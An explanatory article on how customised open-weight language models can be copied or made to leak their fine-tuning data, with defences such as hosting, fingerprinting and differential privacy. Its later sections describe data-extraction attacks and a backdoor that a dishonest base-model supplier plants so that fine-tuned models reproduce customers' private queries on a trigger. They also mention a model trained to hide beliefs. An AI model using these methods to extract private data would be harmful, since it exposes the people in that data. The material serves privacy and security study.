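# Fine-tuned open-weight models: how specialised capabilities leak and how they can be protected

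## How open models are customised, and who might copy the result

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that encode what it can do. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can use the model without asking its developer, inspect its internals and train it further. Companies, universities and public bodies train general-purpose open-weight models on their own records so that the models can, for example, interpret insurance claims reasonably well or write one firm's in-house code. They then publish the customised model, sell it or run it as a service.

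Fine-tuning means training a general-purpose base model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. This gives the developer something worth taking. A rival might obtain the file that holds the new weights, or imitate the model using its answers to thousands of questions. Someone else might get the model to repeat private records from its training data. A developer who deliberately leaves a capability out of a model before publishing it faces a different problem, because users can fine-tune the model too and may restore the capability.

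"Open-weight" is a less demanding label than "open-source". De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires training data and code, and that most downloadable models don't meet it. The difference matters little for copying, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

### What fine-tuning changes

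Privacy is one reason to start from an open model. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of adapting models to sensitive data under a formal privacy guarantee. Every closed-model method it tested exposed customers' queries to the model's provider, while training an open model locally did not. On a sentiment-classification test, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for an organisation to train and run itself, scored 96.0%, and GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model, scored 95.9%. Answering 10,000 queries cost $0.78 with the open model and $138 with the closed one, though much of that gap arose because the closed-model method ran each query through 100 different prompts. The models are now old and the prices are no guide to an ordinary deployment, but the privacy finding does not depend on either.

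Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Training starts from the base weights Φ₀ and works through pairs of an input x and a desired output y, nudging the weights each time in the direction that makes the desired output more probable. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the aim is to maximise

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is the log-probability of each token yₜ (a word or piece of a word) given the input and the tokens before it, summed over all the examples. The result is Φ₀ + ΔΦ, and the change ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, every customised copy took up 350 gigabytes.

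Hu's team at Microsoft proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to avoid this. LoRA leaves the base weights alone and learns the change separately, in compressed form. A language model consists mostly of large matrices, and for a matrix W with d rows and k columns LoRA computes

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like its base, and training then alters only A and B. These pairs of small matrices, one pair for each weight matrix that the developer chooses to adapt, make up the LoRA adapter.

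A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so each has 65,536 parameters and together they have 131,072, about 0.8% of the original. At two bytes per parameter, the full matrix takes up 33.6 megabytes and its adapter about a quarter of a megabyte. The reduction can be larger over a whole model, because a developer need not adapt every matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix, at rank 4, and cut the file for each customised GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

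How well such a small change works depends on how much the model has to learn. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. LoRA did as well on small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, but fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and receives a score, rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. The company's explanation is that the scores give the adapter little information to store. By its rough count, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit of feedback per attempt, supply 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

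Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this to an extreme. By training 13 numbers (26 bytes), they raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked answers reached only 83%. But elsewhere the paper lists the untrained model's score as 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work, which would leave a gain of under four points. The team also notes that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Since 26 bytes cannot hold much mathematics, the training more likely switched on a skill the base model already had. A company that wants to teach a model thousands of pages of private facts will need a far bigger change.

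In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different internal structure, even when the resulting models score equally. A technique that isolates a LoRA change may therefore not work on a fully fine-tuned model.

### What a public base gives away

Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA from the merged weights restores the base weights, which helps operators switch between tasks. Anyone who has both the customised weights and the public base can instead subtract the base to recover BA, apart from rounding: W′ − W = BA. This weight difference contains everything the customiser added and nothing else.

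A thief who gets only the adapter file has, in effect, the whole product, because the rest is a free download. An imitator who never sees the customiser's weights also benefits, because they can start from the same base, which already has fluent language and textbook knowledge, and train it only in what the customiser added. Someone trying to reproduce a closed model from nothing would have to train the base as well. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in its study of how to secure model weights.

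RAND's study also assumes that the weights of leading models fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. Adapters are too small to have this protection. Going by the parameter counts from Thinking Machines, a rank-16 adapter covering all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 40 to 50 million parameters, so it fits in under 100 megabytes and would hardly stand out in an office's daily network traffic.

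Some customised models, though, add a great deal to their public base. Composer 2, a programming model from the code-editor company Cursor, began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 for free still lacks the training that used the other three quarters. An imitator must also know which base to download, and Cursor did not mention Kimi in its launch announcement, acknowledging it only after users spotted references to it.

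An adapter can be expensive to produce even if its file is small. Most of the money may have gone into the records it was trained on, which could represent decades of work, and the parameter count doesn't reflect that expense.

### Copying a file and copying behaviour

A thief who copies a model's file gets the same parameter values as the owner. In distillation, one model, the student, instead trains on the outputs of another, the teacher, until it gives similar answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that people too readily identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values. They preferred to see it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second model of another size or design can learn.

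Their basic method uses the teacher's full set of probabilities, including those for the wrong answers. If the teacher gives each possible answer i a raw score vᵢ and the student gives it zᵢ, then the two sets of probabilities are

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)  and  qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and training adjusts the student to minimise the cross-entropy

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. T is a "temperature". Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that the student can learn from the teacher's small preferences among wrong answers, such as that a car looks more like a lorry than like a carrot.

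Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors with ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every example of the digit 3 from the small network's training. After they corrected a single output setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probability of "3" that the large network gave to other digits. This result is a problem for anyone hoping to withhold a capability by never demonstrating it, although the small network was trained on the full probabilities and most customers of a language model see only text.

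With text alone, the procedure is cruder. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe writing N prompts, collecting the target's answers, and training a substitute to minimise the total discrepancy between its answers and the target's. In practice, this is often ordinary fine-tuning with the target's answers in place of human ones. Model extraction is the wider term for using a model's responses to build a substitute or work out some of its parameters. Zhao and colleagues judge it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model that has billions of them, so someone who can only query the model can realistically hope to copy only its behaviour.

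A copied model file reproduces everything in the original, including any training text the model memorised. The owner may never learn of the theft, but if the copy turns up, its parameters will match the original's. A distilled student only approximates its teacher, and its quality is uneven in areas that the training questions didn't cover well. Distillation requires sending queries to the owner's servers, where the owner can watch for them, but the finished student may share no parameters with its teacher.

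### Four ways to supply a customised model

Norvane, an invented company, makes industrial pumps. It fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters on twenty years of private failure reports, test-bench readings and repair notes. The resulting model can identify the likely fault from a few symptoms better than any public model. Norvane now has to decide how others will access it.

Norvane could publish the weights. Customers, students and rivals would all have them, and Norvane could not take them back. De Gregorio lists safeguards that would then stop working, including rate limits, access controls, hardware enclaves and monitoring of use, because each depends on users reaching the model through a system the developer controls. RAND likewise concludes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

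Norvane could also send the weights to a few chosen customers under contract. This is legally very different from publication but technically almost the same, since each customer can do everything a public downloader can, and one careless or disgruntled customer could make the weights public. Norvane might instead send only the adapter and let customers download the base model themselves. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) object to that arrangement in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* because distributing the extra parameters securely gets harder as models grow and as a developer adds more levels of access.

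The third possibility is to install the model on customers' machines inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware meant to hide code and data even from the machine's owner. Large suppliers already sell similar products. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models on customers' own hardware, with or without an outside connection, and its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* points users to training on how to protect weights and prompts while a model runs. This arrangement would appeal to a pump customer because its operating data stays on site, but Norvane has to trust that the hardware will withstand an owner with time, tools and physical access.

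Finally, Norvane could host the model itself and let customers use it through an interface. Norvane would keep control of the weights and could log queries, refuse suspicious ones and close accounts. It could do this even with a model built on an open one. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor trains and runs its Kimi-based model through a hosted platform, under a commercial agreement. The drawback is that customers must send their data to the host. El Feghali and colleagues note that some privacy-sensitive organisations need to run models themselves, which a closed service rules out. Suppliers compete on this point. Mistral, for example, promises that models trained on a client's proprietary data through its *Forge* service can be deployed in whatever environment suits the client's risks.

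Hosting protects the file best, but the answers still go out to every customer, and an imitator needs nothing else.

### Who can see what, and what they might take

The table lists five kinds of people or organisations that might copy a customised model and describes what each could attempt, not how often those attempts succeed.

| Who | What they can see | What they might take |
|---|---|---|
| Public downloader | All published weights, the public base and any output they care to generate | They already have the weights. They might also take training data, through memorised text; the specialised behaviour, by moving it into another model; or a withheld capability, by fine-tuning it back in |
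| Paying customer | Full weights, a sealed installation or only answers, depending on the contract | With full weights, everything open to a public downloader. With a sealed installation, the weights if the seal breaks. With a hosted model, behaviour and some training data |
| Competitor with query access | Its own prompts and the answers, sometimes with probabilities | Behaviour, by distillation; fragments of training data; a withheld capability, if the hosted model has it and the right prompts bring it out. Rarely the weights |
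| Insider | Adapter, merged weights, training records, code and colleagues' know-how | Weights and training data directly, and with them the behaviour and any capability that the company withholds from outsiders |
| Upstream provider (supplier of the base) | The base model in full; the customised model's answers; the training data too, if it also hosts the training | Training data, directly or through a hidden backdoor in the base; behaviour, through queries; the weights, if it hosts them |

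Suppose Norvane publishes a cut-down model for routine maintenance and hosts the full version for paying customers. Anyone can download the cut-down model and subtract the base model's weights to isolate what Norvane added. They may also try to restore the missing diagnostic skill by training on public manuals and a few dozen fault reports from a friendly pump operator. How well this works depends partly on whether the skill was ever in the published weights. Training may suppress a skill without erasing it, and reviving a suppressed skill could take much less data than teaching a new one.

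Paying customers of the hosted version see only the model's answers, and so does a competitor, who may well have signed up under another name. Either could submit several thousand descriptions of pump faults, save the replies and train the same open base model on them. The substitute would probably do well on common faults and badly on rare ones, because its training data would cover only the faults someone thought to ask about. If Norvane had instead shipped the weights under contract, anyone who had them could copy the model without querying it.

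Norvane's insider is by far the best placed to copy its model. An engineer who copies the adapter and the failure reports has both the product and the data used to train it. Some valuable knowledge isn't in any file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that technical know-how is scattered across code, documents and people, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal it. Encrypting Norvane's weights wouldn't protect this knowledge, which might include the discovery that reports from before a certain year degrade the model, or that a particular way of writing up test readings doubles its accuracy.

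The provider of the base model could obtain some of Norvane's training data, even though Norvane downloaded the base and trained it on its own machines. Hanke and colleagues are right that local training keeps the records out of the provider's direct sight. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* that a dishonest provider could plant a backdoor in the base that later makes the customised model reproduce its training queries. To use the backdoor, the provider only needs to send prompts to the customised model, as any customer can.

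### Trade secrets, personal data and dangerous capabilities

What Norvane stands to lose through these routes is not all of one kind, and the protections differ accordingly.

Norvane's trade secrets are worth money because rivals lack them. If they leak, Norvane itself bears the loss, so it can weigh the cost of security against the sales at stake and may reasonably accept some leakage. A copy that arrives three years late, or gets half the rare faults wrong, does limited damage. Controlling who holds the weights helps, as do contracts, limits on bulk querying and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a distinctive property of the model that helps to show where a suspicious product came from.

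The failure reports also contain personal data, including site engineers' names and telephone numbers and a few descriptions of injuries. These people have no share in Norvane's profits and never agreed to the risk. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to deployed language models, warns that a fine-tuned model may disclose personal information, access keys or proprietary data in ordinary responses. Hiding the weights does not prevent this, and a low average leakage rate is not enough, because a single disclosed record can cause harm. It is more useful for Norvane to remove names before training, or to train with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. Differential privacy would do little to protect Norvane's trade secrets, however. If the secret is that a certain seal fails above a certain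 temperature, and hundreds of reports show this, the pattern would remain largely intact.

If the records also explained how to disable the pressure-relief controls in a water plant, the copy could harm the public, whether or not it was legal or Norvane lost a sale. RAND distinguishes preventing this kind of harm from protecting commercial interests as a reason for security, and it motivates much of the argument over open-weight release. De Gregorio cites an early-2025 evaluation in which DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, correctly answered over 90% of a set of questions on offensive cyber operations, but concedes that multiple-choice tests have limits. Correct answers on such a test don't show that a model could carry out an attack.

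A fingerprint can prove where a dangerous model came from, but neither fingerprinting nor secrecy about the training data makes the model less dangerous, and even one copy in the wrong hands may be too many. The remaining options are to keep the weights from people who should not have them, or to keep the dangerous capability out of the weights they do have. De Gregorio favours restricting particular high-risk capabilities over restricting whole models, with open core weights and stricter access to the sensitive parts, but admits that this is technically hard. El Feghali and colleagues have built small experimental models along those lines, in which a secret key rearranges some of the published weights to unlock a restricted capability. Norvane's cut-down public model is the simplest version of the same idea. It is safe to publish only if the material about the controls is truly absent and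 an outsider with the manuals cannot train it back in over a weekend.

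## Experiments that recover the fine-tuning data

Norvane has never released its failure reports, but a model trained on them may hold much of their information. The model is certainly large enough, since eight billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, whereas a whole fine-tuning dataset may be less than one gigabyte, as Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*.

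An outsider might want to find public text that would train an equally good model, recover close copies of the original examples, or learn what the training was about. A rival building a competing product would need only the public text. The engineers named in the reports have more reason to worry about close copies.

### Public text that does the same job

Morris and colleagues start from the difference in weights between the base and fine-tuned models. Their method, SELECT, searches a large public collection for texts that would have pushed the base model towards the fine-tuned weights. It doesn't generate the texts from scratch because words can't be adjusted in small steps, unlike the pixels that researchers have adjusted to reconstruct training images.

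The fine-tuned model first labels every text in the collection. If it sorts news into four categories, it assigns each text to one of the four, however badly the text fits. For each labelled text x, SELECT then works out the small change g(x) that training on x would make to the base weights. (This is the gradient of the training loss with its sign reversed.) If θ₀ stands for the base weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the aim is to find a set of texts B that maximises

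Σ g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over every x in B

The product is large when training on x would have moved the weights the way they actually moved.

SELECT adds texts one at a time and keeps a running total of their weight changes, each time choosing the text that brings the total's direction closest to that of the weight difference. Choosing the texts that score highest individually would maximise the formula as written, but it works badly in practice because those texts are often near-duplicates. Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning raised both by the same amount. One text would raise them by 2 and 1, a near-duplicate would do the same, and a third text would raise them by 1 and 2. All three score equally on their own, but after choosing the first, SELECT would add the third, because together they raise both weights by 3, which is exactly the right direction. Adding the near-duplicate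 would still favour the first weight.

Gradients change as training proceeds, so SELECT repeats the calculation at several points on a straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights. To reduce computation, it uses only the gradients for the model's last layer and compresses each one to 4,096 numbers.

For the classification tests, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million parameters, on 10,000 examples. SELECT then picked 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the team trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Similar tests with two Llama models used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and has a best possible score of 1.

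| Test | Random public text | Text chosen by SELECT | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 topics (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, 2 classes of film review (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (perplexity, lower is better) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

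The AG News result is the most impressive, but part of it comes from ordinary distillation. Training on random passages labelled by the fine-tuned model gave 65.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Taking the 1,000 top-scoring passages all at once gave 48.0%, so the step-by-step selection matters. On the smaller Llama model, a much simpler method did nearly as well as SELECT. Choosing the texts that the model predicted best, without using the weight difference, gave a perplexity of 2.63, compared with 2.61 for SELECT. The experiments also used a validation set to choose the best version of each retrained model, and a real outsider might not have one.

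SELECT finds useful substitutes for the original records but does not recover them. In the AG News test, the models were trained on news articles, and SELECT returned Wikipedia passages. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the chosen texts and the true training data. On AG News, it fell only from 1.11 for random text to 1.07, compared with about 0.69 when true examples replaced all the chosen texts. In the Llama tests, the distance barely changed. The paper gives contradictory accounts of which of two text collections supplied the training data for those tests and which served as the search pool, but by its own measures the two were already very similar.

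SELECT's results depend heavily on which public text it searches. A DBPedia classifier reached 60.3% when SELECT searched DBPedia-type articles and 11.3% when it searched film reviews. A rival with Norvane's weights could probably find decent substitutes for the routine part of the training data in pump manuals and maintenance forums, but twenty years of test-bench readings have no public equivalent. If some of the reports had already leaked onto the web, though, SELECT might help pick them out, because its choices became more useful and closer to the true data as the team mixed more of the real training examples into the pool.

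### Sampling close copies of the examples

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce its training examples, word for word or in close paraphrase. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a very simple way to make a model do this.

Chat models use a template with special markers to show where the user's message and the reply begin. Developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training, the later stages that turn a general text predictor into an assistant, so text generated after the markers tends to resemble post-training data. Barbero and colleagues gave models just the opening of the template, stopping where the user's message would begin. The models then generated a user question and answered it. Others had already used this method to produce synthetic training data, but Barbero and colleagues wanted to know how much of the output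 was in the original dataset.

To check for memorisation, the researchers needed a model with public training data, so they chose OLMo 2, whose first post-training stage used 939,000 examples. They turned each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared every generated sample with its nearest match. They counted a similarity of 0.95 or more as memorisation, a threshold they chose after reading pairs at various similarity levels.

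Most earlier work compared the texts' characters rather than their embeddings. In one case the model produced an arithmetic question from the training set with the same calculation and correct answer, but different wrong options. Its similarity to the original was 0.986 using embeddings but only 0.699 using character matching, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. The team estimates that character matching misses at least 90% of the data that can be extracted.

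This way of counting suits someone collecting training material, for whom a maths problem with different wrong options is as good as the original. It can mislead about privacy, because a failure report with the wrong telephone number might score almost 1 without revealing anyone's real number. Barbero and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared earlier in its training. Norvane's reports on common faults would therefore be more exposed than its reports on rare ones, at least to this method.

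The researchers then tested whether the output was good enough to train on. They collected about 930,000 extracted examples, using Google's Gemini 2.5 to filter and tidy them. These were generated samples, and the team had not confirmed each one as a match for a training record. They trained the OLMo 2 7B base model on them, and separately on the original data. Six of the eight test scores were:

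| Test | Trained on original data | Trained on extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The main failure is the 16-point drop in instruction following, which the team suspects happened because the model generated too few examples of that kind. On the other tests, training on the extracted data worked about as well as training on the original, with 850 million tokens instead of 1.3 billion. But the comparison leaves out the base model's scores. A base model already has plenty of general knowledge, so the MMLU score in particular is weak evidence of what the extracted examples contributed. Gemini's filtering may also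 have improved the results.

Models trained by reinforcement learning can also leak their training questions, though they should leak less because the training rewards good answers and never directly teaches the model to predict the questions. Barbero and colleagues used the same method on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a Qwen2.5 model trained by reinforcement learning on public maths problems. The model sometimes produced a training problem word for word, followed by its own reasoning and the correct answer. The probability it gave to some training questions rose a millionfold during reinforcement learning, from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and the team doesn't know why.

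They also trained a Qwen2.5 model on 57,000 such problems, sampled 100,000 new ones from it, filtered them and used 57,000 of those to train a fresh copy of the base model. The second model scored close to the first on four maths benchmarks. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks, because reinforcement learning can bring out mathematical skill that a Qwen2.5 model already has, as the 13-parameter experiment suggested. The team did not train a model on an unrelated set of maths problems for comparison.

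Hosting the model blocks the simple version of this attack, because the service adds the template itself and customers can't submit only part of it. However, Barbero and colleagues cite work suggesting that a user might be able to imitate the template's markers.

### Comparing a model with its base

A rival who doesn't know what a customised model was trained on can often find out by running unrelated text through the model and its public base model and looking at how the two differ.

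Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of base and fine-tuned models, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes as text passes through its layers. They ran 10,000 snippets of web text through both models, subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. Translating these averages into words gave terms related to the training. They also added the difference back into the fine-tuned model while it was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the difference added, a model trained on false facts about baking started describing a cake-baking method.

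The researchers tested 33 models with narrow training. An AI agent that had these clues and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent with only chat access managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The method requires access to the internals of the customised model and its parent, but no prior knowledge of the subject. In tests on two model families, it worked about as well when the researchers replaced the parent with an earlier ancestor that had not yet had chat training.

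The traces seem to be a kind of overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can do slightly better by always favouring baking. Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakens this bias considerably, and even one part web text to ten parts baking made a clear difference. With equal parts, no agent's average score exceeded the score for naming the broad subject. However, the models also absorbed the intended facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A company with varied fine-tuning data may therefore have some unplanned protection.

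This protection is weaker against *Diff Mining*, a method from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026). It compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token. At each position x in a set of ordinary web texts, it calculates

Δᵥ(x) = (fine-tuned model's logit for token v) − (base model's logit for token v)

and notes the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most. It then counts which tokens keep appearing on these lists. The researchers suggest 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions in each. A word can show up this way even if its probability is still too low for the model ever to write it. On a small Qwen model trained on the baking facts, Diff Mining beat activation differences at every mixture the team tried, up to two parts web text to one part baking.

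The team also tried a much harder case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had given it 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward in AI answers, then trained it to hide them. Diff Mining found words connected with at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, reflected a belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. However, Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs to match the words against. An outsider would see "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and have to guess the beliefs behind them. The choice of text also affects the results. Multilingual text revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish that English web pages had not. The method needs full logits from both models and a shared tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens.

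Neither method usually recovers a specific fact. For that, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) developed Contrastive Decoding Diffing in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*. They let the model write freely from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", without the chat template, and choose each token using an exaggerated version of the difference between the models:

log P(token) ∝ (1 + β) log P(token | fine-tuned) − β log P(token | base)

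With β set to 1, this amounts to squaring the fine-tuned model's probability and dividing by the base model's. Suppose the next token in a baking instruction is the oven temperature. The base model gives "350" a probability of 30% and "450" 1%. After training on the false claim that cakes bake best at 450 degrees, the fine-tuned model gives them 30% and 20%. Ordinary sampling would still favour 350, but the contrastive score is 0.3 for 350 (0.30² / 0.30) and 4 for 450 (0.20² / 0.01), more than thirteen times as high. To avoid producing nonsense, the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most likely token.

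Brzozowski and colleagues tested five sets of false facts in each of four models, using 50 samples per model. In 16 of the 20 cases, an AI reader of the samples could recover at least two specific names, numbers or procedures. Three of the four failures involved the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, and results for that model improved with different settings. The method needs no knowledge of the subject and no access to the weights, but it does need complete output probabilities from both models. The researchers say it does not work on services that return only text or the few most likely tokens.

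The samples also contained things that nobody had meant to teach the models. A fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez appeared in all five subjects, from Roman concrete to drug regulation. The AI system that wrote the training documents had invented her and, in four of the subjects, included her in between 25% and 56% of the documents. In the baking data, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the samples, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. A real engineer who signed a large share of Norvane's reports might appear in samples in the same way.

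These models had learned a few facts from many documents written to teach those facts. The team also recovered the kind of task, and even the wording of question templates, from models trained on real reasoning datasets. But a template that recurs in every example is easy for a model to learn, and neither experiment shows that an outsider could recover a detail from a single old report.

A rival might be more interested in the mix of training data, such as how much covered seals and how much covered bearings. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimate these proportions with *WARP*. Like SELECT, WARP creates artificial checkpoints (15 in this case) between the base and the fine-tuned model, and measures whether training on a given example would push the weights towards the final ones. It then averages the scores for each category and converts them into proportions, ideally with a small neural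 network trained on models with known mixtures.

WARP requires more prior knowledge than the methods it was compared with. Besides both sets of weights, the outsider needs a list of the categories and labelled examples from the same source as the training data. With 2,500 such examples, WARP's average error was 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2 Small, two small, old models. If seals made up 30% of the data, an error of 0.046 would give an estimate of about 25% or 35%. Membership inference, which estimates whether each example was in the training data and adds up the results, had errors of 0.063 and 0.141. Without the practised network, WARP's error on BERT was 0.086, worse than membership inference. Huang and colleagues haven't yet shown that WARP works on large language models that have gone through several stages of training.

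### A base model built to leak

Each of these comparisons requires more than the text a hosted model returns, but the backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted in base models works through text alone.

To plant a backdoor, a dishonest supplier trains the base model on an extra task before releasing it. Each example pairs a secret instruction, which includes an opening word such as "What", with a real user query from the supplier's own data that starts with that word. If no query starts with the word, the model is trained to decline. The model learns a general link between the instruction and the queries in its training data, and this link extends to a customer's private queries when the customer later fine-tunes the model on them. The doctored models did as well as clean ones on general tests, so customers would have no obvious reason to suspect them.

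The team fine-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, either general instructions or a mixture that included questions about finance. To guess how the private queries began, they took common opening words from public datasets. Fifty words covered 88.5% of the general queries and 96.4% of the finance set. The team then drew 2,000 samples for each word and recovered up to 76.3% of the queries verbatim.

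The 94.9% figure, from the largest model, relies on assumptions more generous to the attacker. The attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with each, and drew 200 samples for every query in the dataset, a million in total. Even the realistic attack takes 100,000 samples for 50 opening words, and a host that monitors bulk use could well notice so many near-identical requests.

Most of the leakage came from the backdoor. With 15,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers recovered 39.6% of the queries if the base had a backdoor and 5.0% if it didn't. But the backdoor can only bring out what the model has memorised, and Zhang and colleagues trace the memorisation to a common setting in fine-tuning software. The training objective that Hu and colleagues give for LoRA counts only the tokens of the desired answer y. Many programs also count the tokens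 of the query x, so that training maximises

Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) + Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The first sum trains the model to predict the customer's question, which it never has to do in normal use. The version of Hugging Face's popular TRL training library that the team cites included this sum by default.

Leaving out the first sum is an obvious precaution with almost no downside. If the explanation is right, it should weaken the attack considerably, but this is an inference, and the team discusses only other defences at length. It would also protect only the queries. If Norvane's training pairs had the symptoms in the query and the fault in the answer, the faults would not be protected, because the model has to learn the answers. A company that trains on plain documents can't take this precaution, because its model learns to predict every word and there is no separate query to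 leave out.

One tested defence was to ask a newly downloaded model for its training queries and check whether it was suspiciously good at producing them. This worked when the secret instruction was in ordinary English. A similar request recovered 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% from a clean model. The defence failed when the supplier used a nonsense phrase as the trigger, because the request then recovered only 6.2%. Fine-tuning for longer to remove the backdoor made the leak worse, because the model memorised more of the private data. Differential privacy was the only measure that nearly stopped the leak.

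### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Formally, a training procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Apart from that allowance, if ε is 0.1, adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, so studying the model reveals very little about whether the record was there. If ε is 4, the same change can make an outcome up to about 55 times as likely. The usual training method caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise to every update.

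Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 maths problems. Without differential privacy, samples from the model matched the training queries for 50.9% of their length on average, and the model solved 14.0% of a separate set of problems. With differential privacy at ε = 4, the match fell to 0.9%, but accuracy fell to 1.2%. Training with differential privacy also took about one and a half times as much time and memory.

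The results at the weakest privacy setting make it unclear what the test measured. At ε = 100 the formal guarantee is practically worthless, since e¹⁰⁰ is a 44-digit number, yet the match was only 1.3% and accuracy only 4.6%. The capping and noise most likely kept the model from learning much, which left little to leak. Private training reduces accuracy far less on other tasks. The Llama 3 model that scored 96.0% on Hanke and colleagues' sentiment test was trained under a formal privacy guarantee. Sorting text by sentiment is much easier than solving maths problems, and Norvane's fault diagnosis probably lies somewhere in between, so the company would have to measure the loss of accuracy on its own data.

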